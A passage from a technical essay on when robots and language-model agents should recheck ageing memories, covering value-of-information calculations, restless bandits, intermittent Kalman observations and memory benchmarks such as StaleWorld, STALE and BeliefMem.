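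The right time to check therefore depends on what the robot is about to do as well as on the memory's age. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address stored sixty days ago. An agent can use it unchecked to send routine documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable, so a single expiry date for each memory is not enough.

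A check also has no value unless it could change the action. If the robot will go to the old cell whatever the check shows, its expected loss from going there is the same, on average, as without the check, and the check adds a loss of its own. Wang and colleagues point out that a program will therefore never check if it scores checks by how much they reduce the risk of one fixed action.

Acting cautiously can postpone a check. Suppose the robot can approach the cell in a way that adds a loss of 0.5 but reduces the loss from a missing cube from 10 to 3. The expected loss of this cautious approach is 0.5 + 3p, compared with 10p for acting normally and 1 for checking. The robot should act normally up to step 3, act cautiously from step 4 to step 9, and check from step 10 onward.

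### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule is based on a single action, but a check may also help with later ones. Suppose the robot reports the cube's position to another machine at every step. Each wrong report adds a loss of 10, and the robot can discover its errors only by checking, which also shows the cube's current position. If it follows the rule by checking every sixth step, its average loss is 0.65 per step, counting both wrong reports and checks. Checking every third step reduces this to 0.53. For small hazard rates, the best interval is roughly √(2c/(LH)), which is 3.2 steps here.

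If the robot needs the cube only once, at step 50, it should check just before it acts. An early check helps little because a cube that was in place at step 6 has a 59% chance of having moved by step 50.

Checks can also be wrong. Suppose a check gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and abandoning a correct memory again loses 2. Checking is then worthwhile only from step 7 to step 16, compared with step 6 to step 34 for a perfect check. From step 17, the robot does better to abandon the memory without checking. Wang and colleagues prove that the best first move can change in a similar way as the loss from acting on a false memory grows, from acting to checking and then to declining without a check. If the check is imperfect, a large enough loss always makes it better to decline, even when the check indicates that the memory is correct.

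Two checks may be worthwhile together when neither is worthwhile alone. Suppose the robot needs both the red and the blue cube for an assembly, and its memory of each has a 30% chance of being stale. Starting with a cube missing loses 10, and postponing the job loses 2. If the robot confirms only one cube, starting still has an expected loss of 3, so it should postpone anyway. But if each check adds a loss of 0.3, the robot can reduce its expected loss from 2 to 1.53 by checking one cube, checking the other only if the first is there, and postponing if either is missing. A program that plans only one check ahead would postpone without checking.

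A check may also do harm beyond its immediate penalty. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) considers apps that send people surveys about their emotions. The answers help the app choose its next action, but the surveys may have negative effects later.

These complications don't always require an elaborate planner. Engineers who inspect ageing structures face a similar problem. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that, for a single component, inspecting at fixed intervals or whenever the probability of failure passes a threshold does about as well as an optimal POMDP strategy. In the reporting example, the best threshold on p is between 0.04 and 0.06, well below the 0.1 that the simple rule gives. An engineer can find such a threshold by simulation.

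### When observations arrive by chance

Sometimes the robot can't choose when to observe, because a sensor or radio link delivers readings only part of the time. Control engineers have studied this problem using the Kalman filter, which estimates a continuously changing quantity from noisy readings. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) examines systems in which each reading arrives with a fixed probability. The filter's error can grow without limit if that probability is below a critical value.

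In a simplified case, an error grows by 20% at every step without a reading, and each reading removes it. The squared error grows by a factor of 1.44 per missed reading, so its average stays bounded only if the probability of a miss multiplied by 1.44 is below 1. This requires readings to arrive at least 31% of the time. Keeping the average size of the error bounded requires only 17%, by the same calculation with a factor of 1.2. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) proves that the critical probability depends on the error measure in this way, so an engineer has to decide which measure matters before setting a minimum rate.

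The cube has no such critical rate, because its remembered position can't be wrong by more than the width of the floor. A critical rate arises when unobserved errors compound, as with the angle of a pole that is starting to fall.

### Many memories and few checks

A robot usually remembers more facts than it can check. Suppose its next job depends on three objects, and it can make only one check before starting.

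| Object | Hazard rate | Steps since last seen | Probability of staleness | Loss if stale | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.02 | 6 | 0.114 | 10 | 1.14 |
| Blue cube | 0.005 | 30 | 0.140 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Refrigerator | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.010 | 50 | 0.50 |

It should check the red cube, although that memory is the newest and the refrigerator's would cause the largest loss.

Choosing checks over a longer period is a restless bandit problem. In a restless bandit, a set of items, or "arms", keep changing whether or not the agent attends to them, and the agent can attend to only a few at a time. *Optimal Threshold Type Policies for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2026) describes how the belief about an unobserved item follows the prediction step of the Bayesian filter.

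If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate this belief from each item's last observed state and the time since it last selected that item, which *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence in Restless Bandits* (2023) calls the delay. A recurrent network has to hold equivalent information for every object it might check. Many networks have no reliable clock, so an engineer could supply the delays as extra inputs.

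Checking the item with the highest expected loss is not always best in the long run. If an object moves at almost every step, its position will be uncertain again straight after the check, while a check on a steadier object may remain useful for a long time. The Whittle index accounts for these future benefits. It is calculated separately for each item, as the penalty per check at which the agent would be indifferent between checking and not checking. The agent then checks the items with the highest index. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) applies the index to items that reveal their state only when selected.

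That paper assumes items change independently. If several cubes might move together, such as when someone tidies the floor, adding up a separate value for each cube would underestimate what a check is worth.

### Memories that prevent their own correction

Some stale memories get corrected in normal use. If the robot wrongly remembers that a corridor is open, it will drive into the obstacle and find out. But if it wrongly remembers that the corridor is blocked, it will take another route and never see that the obstacle has gone. The same happens when a software agent remembers that a tool is broken and stops trying it.

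Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* demonstrated both cases with agents that learned a model of a maze and used it to plan. In one experiment, the short path closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. Agents using a method called Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps. In the other experiment, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old path stayed open. The only agent that found the shortcut was a version of Dyna-Q with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently.

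Sutton's agents used a bonus proportional to the square root of the number of steps since they last tried an action in a given place. The bonus grows without limit, so the agents eventually retry even an action that looks poor. They earned slightly less reward while the maze stayed the same, because they kept testing paths that had not changed. They also always knew where they were and kept a separate timer for every action, advantages that a recurrent agent may lack.

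The simple checking rule can preserve this kind of error. Suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 2 for each trip by the detour and 3 for looking at the corridor it remembers as blocked. Even if the corridor were certainly clear, checking would save only 2 on this trip, so a robot following the rule would never check. But if there is a one in three chance that the corridor has cleared and the robot has 50 trips left, checking would save about 33 on average. Unless the robot counts those later trips, it will keep taking the detour.

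Avoiding an option can bias a learner's estimate even if the learner still tries it occasionally. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) analyses the "hot stove effect", in which learners correct overestimates by trying an option again but leave underestimates uncorrected. In his example, an option has a true average payoff of zero. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first results were good on average but only once more if they were bad. The learner's final average is below zero 58.7% of the time, because after a bad start it gathers little further evidence to offset the early results.

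Even careful reasoning does not remove this imbalance. Denrell proves that the beliefs of Bayesian learners are correct on average, but under his assumptions most learners underestimate an option if they try it more often after good results. In his analysis, the option never changes. If a broken tool were later repaired, an agent that seldom tried it would also be relying on bad experiences that were out of date.

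### Keeping several explanations

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system, BeliefMem, meant to prevent these self-reinforcing errors in language agents. In the paper's example, an agent's requests to an online service, "API X", time out several times. An ordinary written memory might store "API X failed", and the agent would then avoid the service. BeliefMem also stores the possibility that the service was temporarily limiting requests, and gives each explanation a probability.

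A new explanation starts with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports it, the system applies the "noisy-OR" rule

new p = 1 − (1 − old p) × (1 − Δ),

where Δ is the strength of the new evidence as estimated by a language model. The result cannot exceed 0.99. For example, evidence of strength 0.5 raises a probability of 0.8 to 0.9. If an observation supports a contradictory explanation, the old one falls to 0.25. The probabilities of competing explanations don't have to add up to 1, and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities.

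Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on questions about long conversations (LoCoMo) and on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld). With GPT-4o-mini, an old model, BeliefMem scored 42.4 on LoCoMo's measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The best competitor, Mem0, scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it and 41.0 according to its developers. On ALFWorld, BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks using half of the available memories. The best competitor completed 54.0%, and an agent without memory completed 22.4%.

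Removing parts of the system shows where the improvement came from.

| Version | LoCoMo score | ALFWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 42.4 | 59.9 |
| All explanations kept, probabilities hidden from the agent | 28.5 | 51.8 |
| Only the most likely explanation kept | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| No updating of stored probabilities | 20.4 | 40.8 |

On ALFWorld, keeping the alternatives accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the complete system and the single-explanation version. On LoCoMo, the probabilities matter more. But the single-explanation version is a weak comparison, because the best competitor on ALFWorld scored nearly twice as high without storing probabilities.

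Liao and colleagues also planted 102 false memories that ranked highly in retrieval. They then supplied ten updates, each chosen at random from correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the false memories as a system that stored one conclusion, and averaged 4.75 updates when it succeeded.

This test supplied the observations, so it doesn't show whether an agent would choose to try API X again. The main ALFWorld tests don't show it either, because Liao and colleagues built the memory from expert demonstrations before the agent started. Keeping the alternative visible makes a retry more likely, but the agent still needs a reason to spend effort on one.

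BeliefMem also never lowers a stored probability just because the entry is old. Old entries are less likely to be retrieved, but an agent that retrieves one sees the same confidence as at the last update. Adding a hazard rate for each kind of fact would correct this. A service that limits requests may recover within minutes, while one that has closed down probably won't return.

### Do trained agents learn to check?

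Reinforcement learning researchers have studied agents that must give up some reward to make an observation. In the usual version, the agent chooses an ordinary action at each step and also decides whether to give up an amount c of reward to see the true state. *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) calculates the value of measuring from the rewards the agent expects with and without it. In the paper's example, the best action without measuring earns 0.8 on average, and measuring lets the agent earn 1 every time, so measuring is worthwhile if c is at most 0.2. The simple checking rule gives the same threshold for a 20% chance of losing 1, but the paper's general formula also includes later rewards.

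To simplify the calculation, their method first chooses the ordinary action as if all uncertainty would disappear at the next step, then decides whether to measure. They prove that this shortcut never loses more than the total cost of measuring at every step. The method can still choose badly when a slightly less rewarding action would have made measurements unnecessary.

An agent can measure less over the course of training without learning when to measure. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, reported that their agent gradually replaced costly measurements with its own estimates. Krale and colleagues found a flaw in the learning rule. Whether or not the agent measured, the rule updated the values of measuring and not measuring with the same outcome, then subtracted the measurement cost from the value of measuring.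 Measuring therefore always ended up with a lower value, by exactly its cost, so the trained agent never measured except during random exploration, even where it should have.

Other agents do learn to measure selectively. *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) found that agents on standard control tasks learned to measure only when necessary once measuring carried a penalty. In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) trained an agent to choose an action and how many times to repeat it before measuring again. The agent measured at 44% of steps when balancing a pole, 69% when swinging up a jointed arm and 39% when landing a spacecraft. These agents had no recurrent memory, and the world changed mainly through their own actions and ordinary physics. They learned how long they could predict the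 effects of their actions, which is different from learning how often somebody else moves a cube.

Recurrent agents can learn, from reward alone, to give up immediate reward to get information. In the 2016 experiments of Wang and colleagues, the LSTM that adjusted to different rates of change also learned a task with eleven options. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5, and the others gave 1. The eleventh gave 0.55 on average, but the exact amount revealed which option gave 5. The trained agent chose the eleventh option once, then took the best option for the rest of the five-step episode.

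The best option stayed the same throughout each episode, however, so the agent never needed to look twice. In the task with changing payoffs, either choice gave information about both options, so the agent never had to return to a neglected one. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn also list earlier recurrent agents that gave up reward to take measurements, but note that most tests in the field used only a few simple tasks. None of the experiments described here shows that a trained recurrent agent will return to check an ageing memory as often as the hazard rate warrants. Language agents often fail to check unprompted. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) found that they looked up the source of a settled-looking restriction in only about one episode in five.

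To test for this skill, the engineer could give the robot a "look" action with a known penalty and vary the hazard rate, the age of the memory and the loss from a wrong action. The robot should look more often as any of these three rises, up to the point where it does better to abandon the memory. It should look less often as the penalty for looking rises. Before its first look, it cannot tell changed episodes from unchanged ones, so it should be equally likely to look in both, and not every look in an unchanged episode should count as a mistake.

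## What agents with written memory show about silent change

Many language-model agents keep their memory outside the network, as notes in plain text. Before each task, a program selects the notes that look relevant and adds them to the model's input. A tester can read a note, date it, make it false by changing one fact in the world, or delete it without changing the others. None of this is easy with a recurrent state, so the most detailed measurements of silent change come from agents with written memory.

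These measurements also help to separate three failures that can look identical from outside. If the robot walks to column 2, row 3 after somebody has moved the red cube, it may have had no evidence of the move, had evidence and overlooked it, or registered the move and gone to the old cell anyway. In the first case the robot needs to look again, in the second it needs to make better use of what it observes, and in the third it needs to learn to act on the change it has registered.

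### Databases that change between tasks

In November 2026, Ren and Zhang released StaleWorld, a benchmark of 787 tasks in simulated apps such as a music player, a payment service and an address book. An agent attempts each task six times. The apps return to a saved state before every attempt, but the agent keeps its notes. In the changed version of a task, a program edits the database after the third attempt, which changes the correct answer or recipient for the remaining three attempts. The agent's instruction and list of commands stay the same. In the unchanged version, all six attempts use the original database.

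The unchanged version is a control, because some tasks are hard anyway and agents improve with practice. Ren and Zhang estimate the effect of the edit as a difference in differences:

effect = (late − early success, changed version) − (late − early success, unchanged version)

"Early" means the first three attempts and "late" the last three. An agent that retrieved its notes and used them unchecked went from 0.784 to 0.184 in the changed version and from 0.786 to 0.834 in the unchanged one. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives an estimate of −0.600 − 0.048 = −0.648. A before-and-after comparison of the changed version alone would have given −0.600, leaving out the improvement the agent would otherwise have made.

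The table gives late success on the 700 tasks in the main comparison. The cost index counts one unit for each database call, five for each call to the language model and one for each thousand tokens.

| Memory | Success, unchanged | Success, changed | Effect of the change | Cost per success, unchanged | Cost per success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.724 | 0.689 | −0.028 | 206.7 | 219.3 |
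| Unchecked notes | 0.834 | 0.184 | −0.648 | 82.8 | 379.1 |
| Notes with certificates | 0.807 | 0.706 | −0.097 | 86.8 | 162.9 |
| Notes with perfect detection of changes | 0.807 | 0.719 | −0.086 | 54.6 | 127.2 |

When the task was to answer a question and the agent with unchecked notes had a note from before the edit, it submitted the old answer in all 1,260 attempts. When the task was to act, it chose a wrong target in 143 of 849 late attempts, for example by paying the wrong person. The agent without memory did so once. The agent with unchecked notes still had the highest success rate in these attempts, at 43.3%, compared with 37.1% without memory and 40.6% with certificates, because the notes helped with tasks whose stored details remained useful. A tester should therefore count harmful actions separately from failures, since counting only completed actions would make the unchecked notes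 look best.

The harm from unchecked notes depends on how often facts change. In the changed version of StaleWorld, every task changes. If the averages in the table held for any mixture of changed and unchanged tasks, unchecked notes would succeed more often than no memory when fewer than about 18% of tasks had changed, and more often than notes with certificates when fewer than about 5% had changed. These break-even points don't include the extra harm of a misdirected payment.

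Most of these results come from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that Ren and Zhang ran on two graphics cards. On a smaller set of 100 tasks, a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 0.497 with unchecked notes in the unchanged version and 0.090 in the changed one. Much stronger models might look facts up again more often, but the notes contained no sign that either of these models should.

### Rerunning the queries behind a note

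A certificate is a set of read-only database queries and their results, which the agent stores with a note. Before the agent uses the note, a program reruns the queries. If every result matches, the agent can rely on the note; otherwise, it solves the task from scratch.

The queries depend on the task. For a payment to a friend, the program looks up the phone number and compares the contact and email address with the stored ones. For a fact from a document, it compares a digital fingerprint of the text. For a question about the user's most played song, it compares the library's song list and the play counts of the top three.

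Rerunning the queries adds little cost because it requires no calls to the language model. In the unchanged version, the cost per success was only about 5% higher with certificates than with unchecked notes. In the changed version, certificates led to slightly more successes than no memory, and the cost per success was about a quarter lower.

The certificates rejected all 537 notes that the edits had made false. This was expected, because Ren and Zhang had confirmed beforehand that none of their certificates would accept a false note in the edited databases. Less predictably, the certificates raised no false alarms in 3,271 checks after edits to unrelated records. With the certificates in use, better memory could have improved the results only slightly further. The agent still failed 617 of 2,100 late attempts in the changed version, but only two of those failures involved an old answer or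 a wrong target. In 553 of them, it ran out of steps.

A short certificate can miss changes outside the facts it covers. Suppose the three most played songs have 90, 80 and 70 plays, and a song with 20 plays rises to 120. The list of songs and the three stored counts stay the same, so the certificate still accepts the old top three, which is now wrong. Ren and Zhang built 18 tasks with changes of this kind, and the short certificates missed all 18. Certificates that also scanned the remaining items caught all 18, but needed 27.6 database calls on average instead of 8.8.

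If a stored answer depends on many records, checking it completely may take as much work as solving the task again. In a separate simulation, checking and then using a stored answer based on one fact took 6.04 units, compared with 11.49 for working it out afresh. For totals over many facts, both approaches took 11.52 units.

Ren and Zhang wrote these certificates by hand for known types of task. For 87 tasks of other types, they had the language model write the certificates. After the edits, the model's certificates rejected 34 of 37 false notes. The certificates for the other three left out a relevant fact. The success rate was 0.559, almost the same as without memory (0.552) and much higher than with unchecked notes (0.368). The cost per success was 23% lower than without memory.

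A simpler alternative is to give notes an expiry date, the closest written equivalent of a memory that fades at a fixed rate. Ren and Zhang tested this over ten attempts, with relevant changes at irregular times and edits to unrelated records in between. After the relevant facts had changed, notes that expired after two, three or four attempts gave success rates of 0.696, 0.701 and 0.658. A certificate system that also showed the model which results had changed reached 0.891. While only unrelated records were changing, the shortest expiry time required 7.05 model calls per attempt, compared with 0.94 for the certificates. The fixed expiry times discarded good notes and still let some outdated ones through.

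### Checking the wrong notes

When an agent can check only some of its notes, the simple checking rule favours the note with the highest expected loss, but language agents often choose differently. Nakayashiki gave agents six one-line notes from earlier work, each linked to its source record, and let them open two records before making a business decision. One note stated that a targeted discount had reduced customer retention and must not be used again. In half of the episodes, a newer record had withdrawn this restriction, but agents could learn this only by opening the link. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

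The main experiment used Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. When the note that could most affect the decision stated a firm restriction, the agents opened its link in 20.1% of episodes. When Nakayashiki removed the restriction from the same note, they opened the link in 66.9%.

After the restriction was withdrawn, 77.3% of decisions still followed it when the agents chose their own checks. The agent made the decision that fitted the current facts in all 32 episodes where it had opened the right record, but in only 2 of the other 118. Nakayashiki then reassigned one of the two checks to the critical note, and decisions that fitted the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models showed the same pattern, with a rise from 92 to 247 out of 250. The agents used the correction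 almost every time they saw it, so they failed because they didn't check the right record.

Agents missed the critical record less often when they had more checks. They opened it in 5.3% of episodes with one check, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. Choosing at random would have opened it in 16.7%, 33.3%, 50.0% and 66.7% of episodes, respectively.

Adding the date of the latest source record to every note did not clearly help. Three of the six notes had a newer record, and the dates did not show which of the three mattered. A one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the options being considered worked much better. In a store with three such notes, one of them outdated, the number of decisions that fitted the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. But the outdated note restricted the most tempting option, so selecting notes by relevance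 also happened to pick out the stale one. Nakayashiki did not test the instruction in a store where the relevant restrictions were current and the stale one was elsewhere.

### Outdated notes beside a current map

In SpatialSTALE, Sun and Zhang's August 2026 benchmark, agents crossing ice did not need to check for changes because they could see the whole current grid at every step. In the clustered version, about 14% of the 64 notes are stale. Before the agent moves, the filter has the model check the notes in batches of ten and removes each one that conflicts with the current grid. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a hole when the grid was presented as text.

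| Model | Unfiltered notes | No notes | Filtered notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 28.0 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

Stale notes harmed GPT-4o far more than the other models and barely harmed Qwen3.6-Plus. GLM-5.1's results should be treated with caution, because its reported success rate is the same with filtered notes as with no notes in all three versions of the task, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Stronger models have since appeared.

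When asked to find stale notes, GPT-4o achieved an F1 score above 0.91 on the text grids with changes made before the episode. F1 combines the share of stale notes that a model finds with the share of the notes it flags that are actually stale, and 1 is perfect. But GPT-4o walked into holes when it had the notes and the grid without an instruction to compare them. With unfiltered notes, its fatal episodes lasted 8.5 steps on average and its successful ones 14.5, which suggests that it often followed an outdated route into a hole. The way a program organises the comparison also matters, since GPT-4o still died in 66.0% of episodes when it reviewed all 64 notes in one pass.

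Some models could not find the stale notes when the grid was shown as a picture. The images were readable, since Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887 on them, but GLM-5.1 scored 0.067. GLM-5.1 flagged as stale 5.0% of the "safe" notes whose cells were still safe and 4.5% of those whose cells had become holes, so its judgments hardly depended on what the image showed. It reported complete confidence in every judgment, so filtering notes by stated confidence would not have caught any of these errors.

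Sun and Zhang also used the true state of the grid to remove exactly the stale notes. GPT-4o's success rate was within two percentage points of its rate with the ordinary filter. They conclude that the remaining problem is acting on the filtered notes. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o is bad at crossing the grid, since it also died in 28.0% of episodes when it had no notes. Conversations provide better evidence that models notice a change and then fail to act on it.

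### Knowing about a change without using it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on changes that a conversation only implies. For example, a user says he cycles to work every day and later mentions he has broken his leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should stop assuming he commutes by bicycle. In other cases the later message concerns the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. The benchmark has 400 such cases in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, mostly about unrelated matters.

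Each case has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another assumes that it does, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third is an open request, such as help planning this week's commute, that mentions neither the old fact nor the new one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two kinds of change.

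| System | Direct question | False assumption | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem, a memory system | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' memory system | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

The three questions cover the same cases, so the differences between columns give a minimum for how often a system detected a change but did not use it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 80.5% of direct questions and 22.0% of questions with a false assumption. In at least 58% of cases, then, it identified the fact as outdated when asked directly but answered as if it were still true when the user assumed it was. Changes to a linked fact, such as the broken leg, were harder for nearly every system than changes to the fact itself.

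LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of open requests but answered 78.6% of those requests wrongly. One cause is how it stores new evidence. When new evidence arrived, the related old note was among the top three matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update. The old and new notes then both stayed in memory, with nothing to mark which was current.

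Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to resolve conflicts between old notes and new evidence as soon as the evidence arrives. A language model decides whether each possibly affected note should stay, be replaced, or be marked as stale or unknown. The system also searches related areas of the user's life, so it may check notes about commuting after learning of an injury. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the score was 90.0% on direct questions and only 37.5% on open requests. In more than half of the cases, the system recognised the change when asked but failed to adapt its advice.

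*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) suggests that such errors escape review partly because a reply can depend on an old fact without stating it. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas may suit Seattle without naming the city, so a program that checks each claim in the draft finds none about where the user lives. Automatic reviewers found 44% to 100% of outdated assumptions that a reply or question made explicit, but only 6% to 38% of those in open requests.

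Sun and He's system therefore also starts from the changed facts. It checks the draft against the current value of each one and rewrites the draft if they don't fit. With newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, it scored 73.6% on the STALE benchmark, compared with 68.6% for their previous version. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the method. A version that saw all three questions about a case together reached 87.9%, but a real assistant would not see them together. The system did not improve results on a harder set of cases. Its STALE score can't be compared directly with CUPMem's 68.0%, because CUPMem ran on a much weaker model.

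STALE always supplies evidence of the new situation. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues) includes a test of whether a system recognises that a previously valid answer has become uncertain. The robot faces the same kind of uncertainty when it finds an empty cell.

### Does training help?

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested a written memory that works much like a recurrent state. The agent reads one conversation at a time and rewrites a block of notes of at most 300 characters. It never sees earlier conversations again, so anything it leaves out of the notes is lost. The 78 test questions ask for the current value of a fact that changed between conversations, such as where a friend lives.

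GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions correctly when it could read every conversation and 77% when it had only its notes. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 82% to 63%. In a smaller test with 25 questions, Patel increased the number of conversations from about 2 to about 48, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped from 68% to 28%. It stayed at 28% when the model had 24 times as much room for notes. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 have since appeared.

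These drops reflect forgetting as well as stale memory. For example, when asked where a friend called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. The longer test added unrelated conversations but no more changes. A control with facts that never changed would measure how much accuracy the agent loses through forgetting alone, as the unchanged databases do in StaleWorld.

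Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 2,000 artificial conversations, with a reward of 1 if the final answer gave the current value. Success in training rose from 66% to 97%, after which the tasks were too easy to teach the model more. On the 78 real questions, correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). The result is encouraging but does not show that such training solves the problem, because it came from a single training run and a gain of six questions could be due to chance. The user also always announced the change in a later message, so the experiment did not test silent changes.

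Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarness*, found a larger benefit from training an agent to adapt its notes. They stored each note with the observation it came from. Before acting, the agent compares that observation with the current one and rewrites or rejects the note. It learns this mainly from a reward for completing the task, after a short period of imitation. Qwen2.5-7B completed 85.2% of ALFWorld's household tasks with this method, 76.4% with reinforcement learning and no stored notes, and 52.0% with reinforcement learning and unmodified notes from Mem0. But the notes in *MemHarness* contain general advice from earlier tasks, and the researchers did not silently change the world to make a particular note false. Their results support training agents to question a memory that does not fit the situation, which is only part of what the robot needs.

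### What carries over to recurrent agents

StaleWorld's paired design does not require readable notes, so it can be applied to a recurrent agent that keeps its memory state across several attempts. An engineer can compare the agent's early and late success in matched runs and subtract in the same way.

A tester can also separate the three failures in a recurrent agent. The matched runs show whether the robot had any evidence. A probe of the memory state replaces the direct question, and swapping memory states shows whether the error lies in the memory or in the choice of action. High probe accuracy does not guarantee good behaviour, just as CUPMem's 90.0% on direct questions does not.

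The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to recurrent agents. Language models learn from human text and are rewarded for being helpful, which may lead them to accept what a note or a user states. How much a recurrent agent relies on its memory depends instead on the worlds it was trained in, so it may behave quite differently from GPT-4o on the ice.

A recurrent network cannot reread an earlier observation, so it has to resolve conflicts between old and new information when the new observation arrives, as CUPMem does. Whether it can do so depends on how well it can overwrite its state. Attention measurements by Chao and colleagues on two Qwen models suggest that language models often work differently. They found only weak links from the new conversation back to the old one, and much clearer links from the question to both. These models seem to compare the two conversations when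 a question requires it. A recurrent agent can do the same only if its state still holds both versions.

Certificates depend more heavily on separate entries, because the program needs a list of the facts behind each stored answer, and a recurrent state contains no such list. Deleting a single false note also requires separate entries. An engineer could keep a small table next to the network that records where each object was last seen, when it was seen, and where to look to confirm its position. The robot could then check that position again before an important action, while the recurrent state handled everything else.

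The engineer would still have to decide what the robot should check when it looks. Suppose its task is to fetch the nearest cube, and its table lists the red one as nearest. If the robot only confirms that the red cube is still in place, it will miss a blue cube that somebody has since put closer, just as the three-song certificate missed the song that rose to the top.
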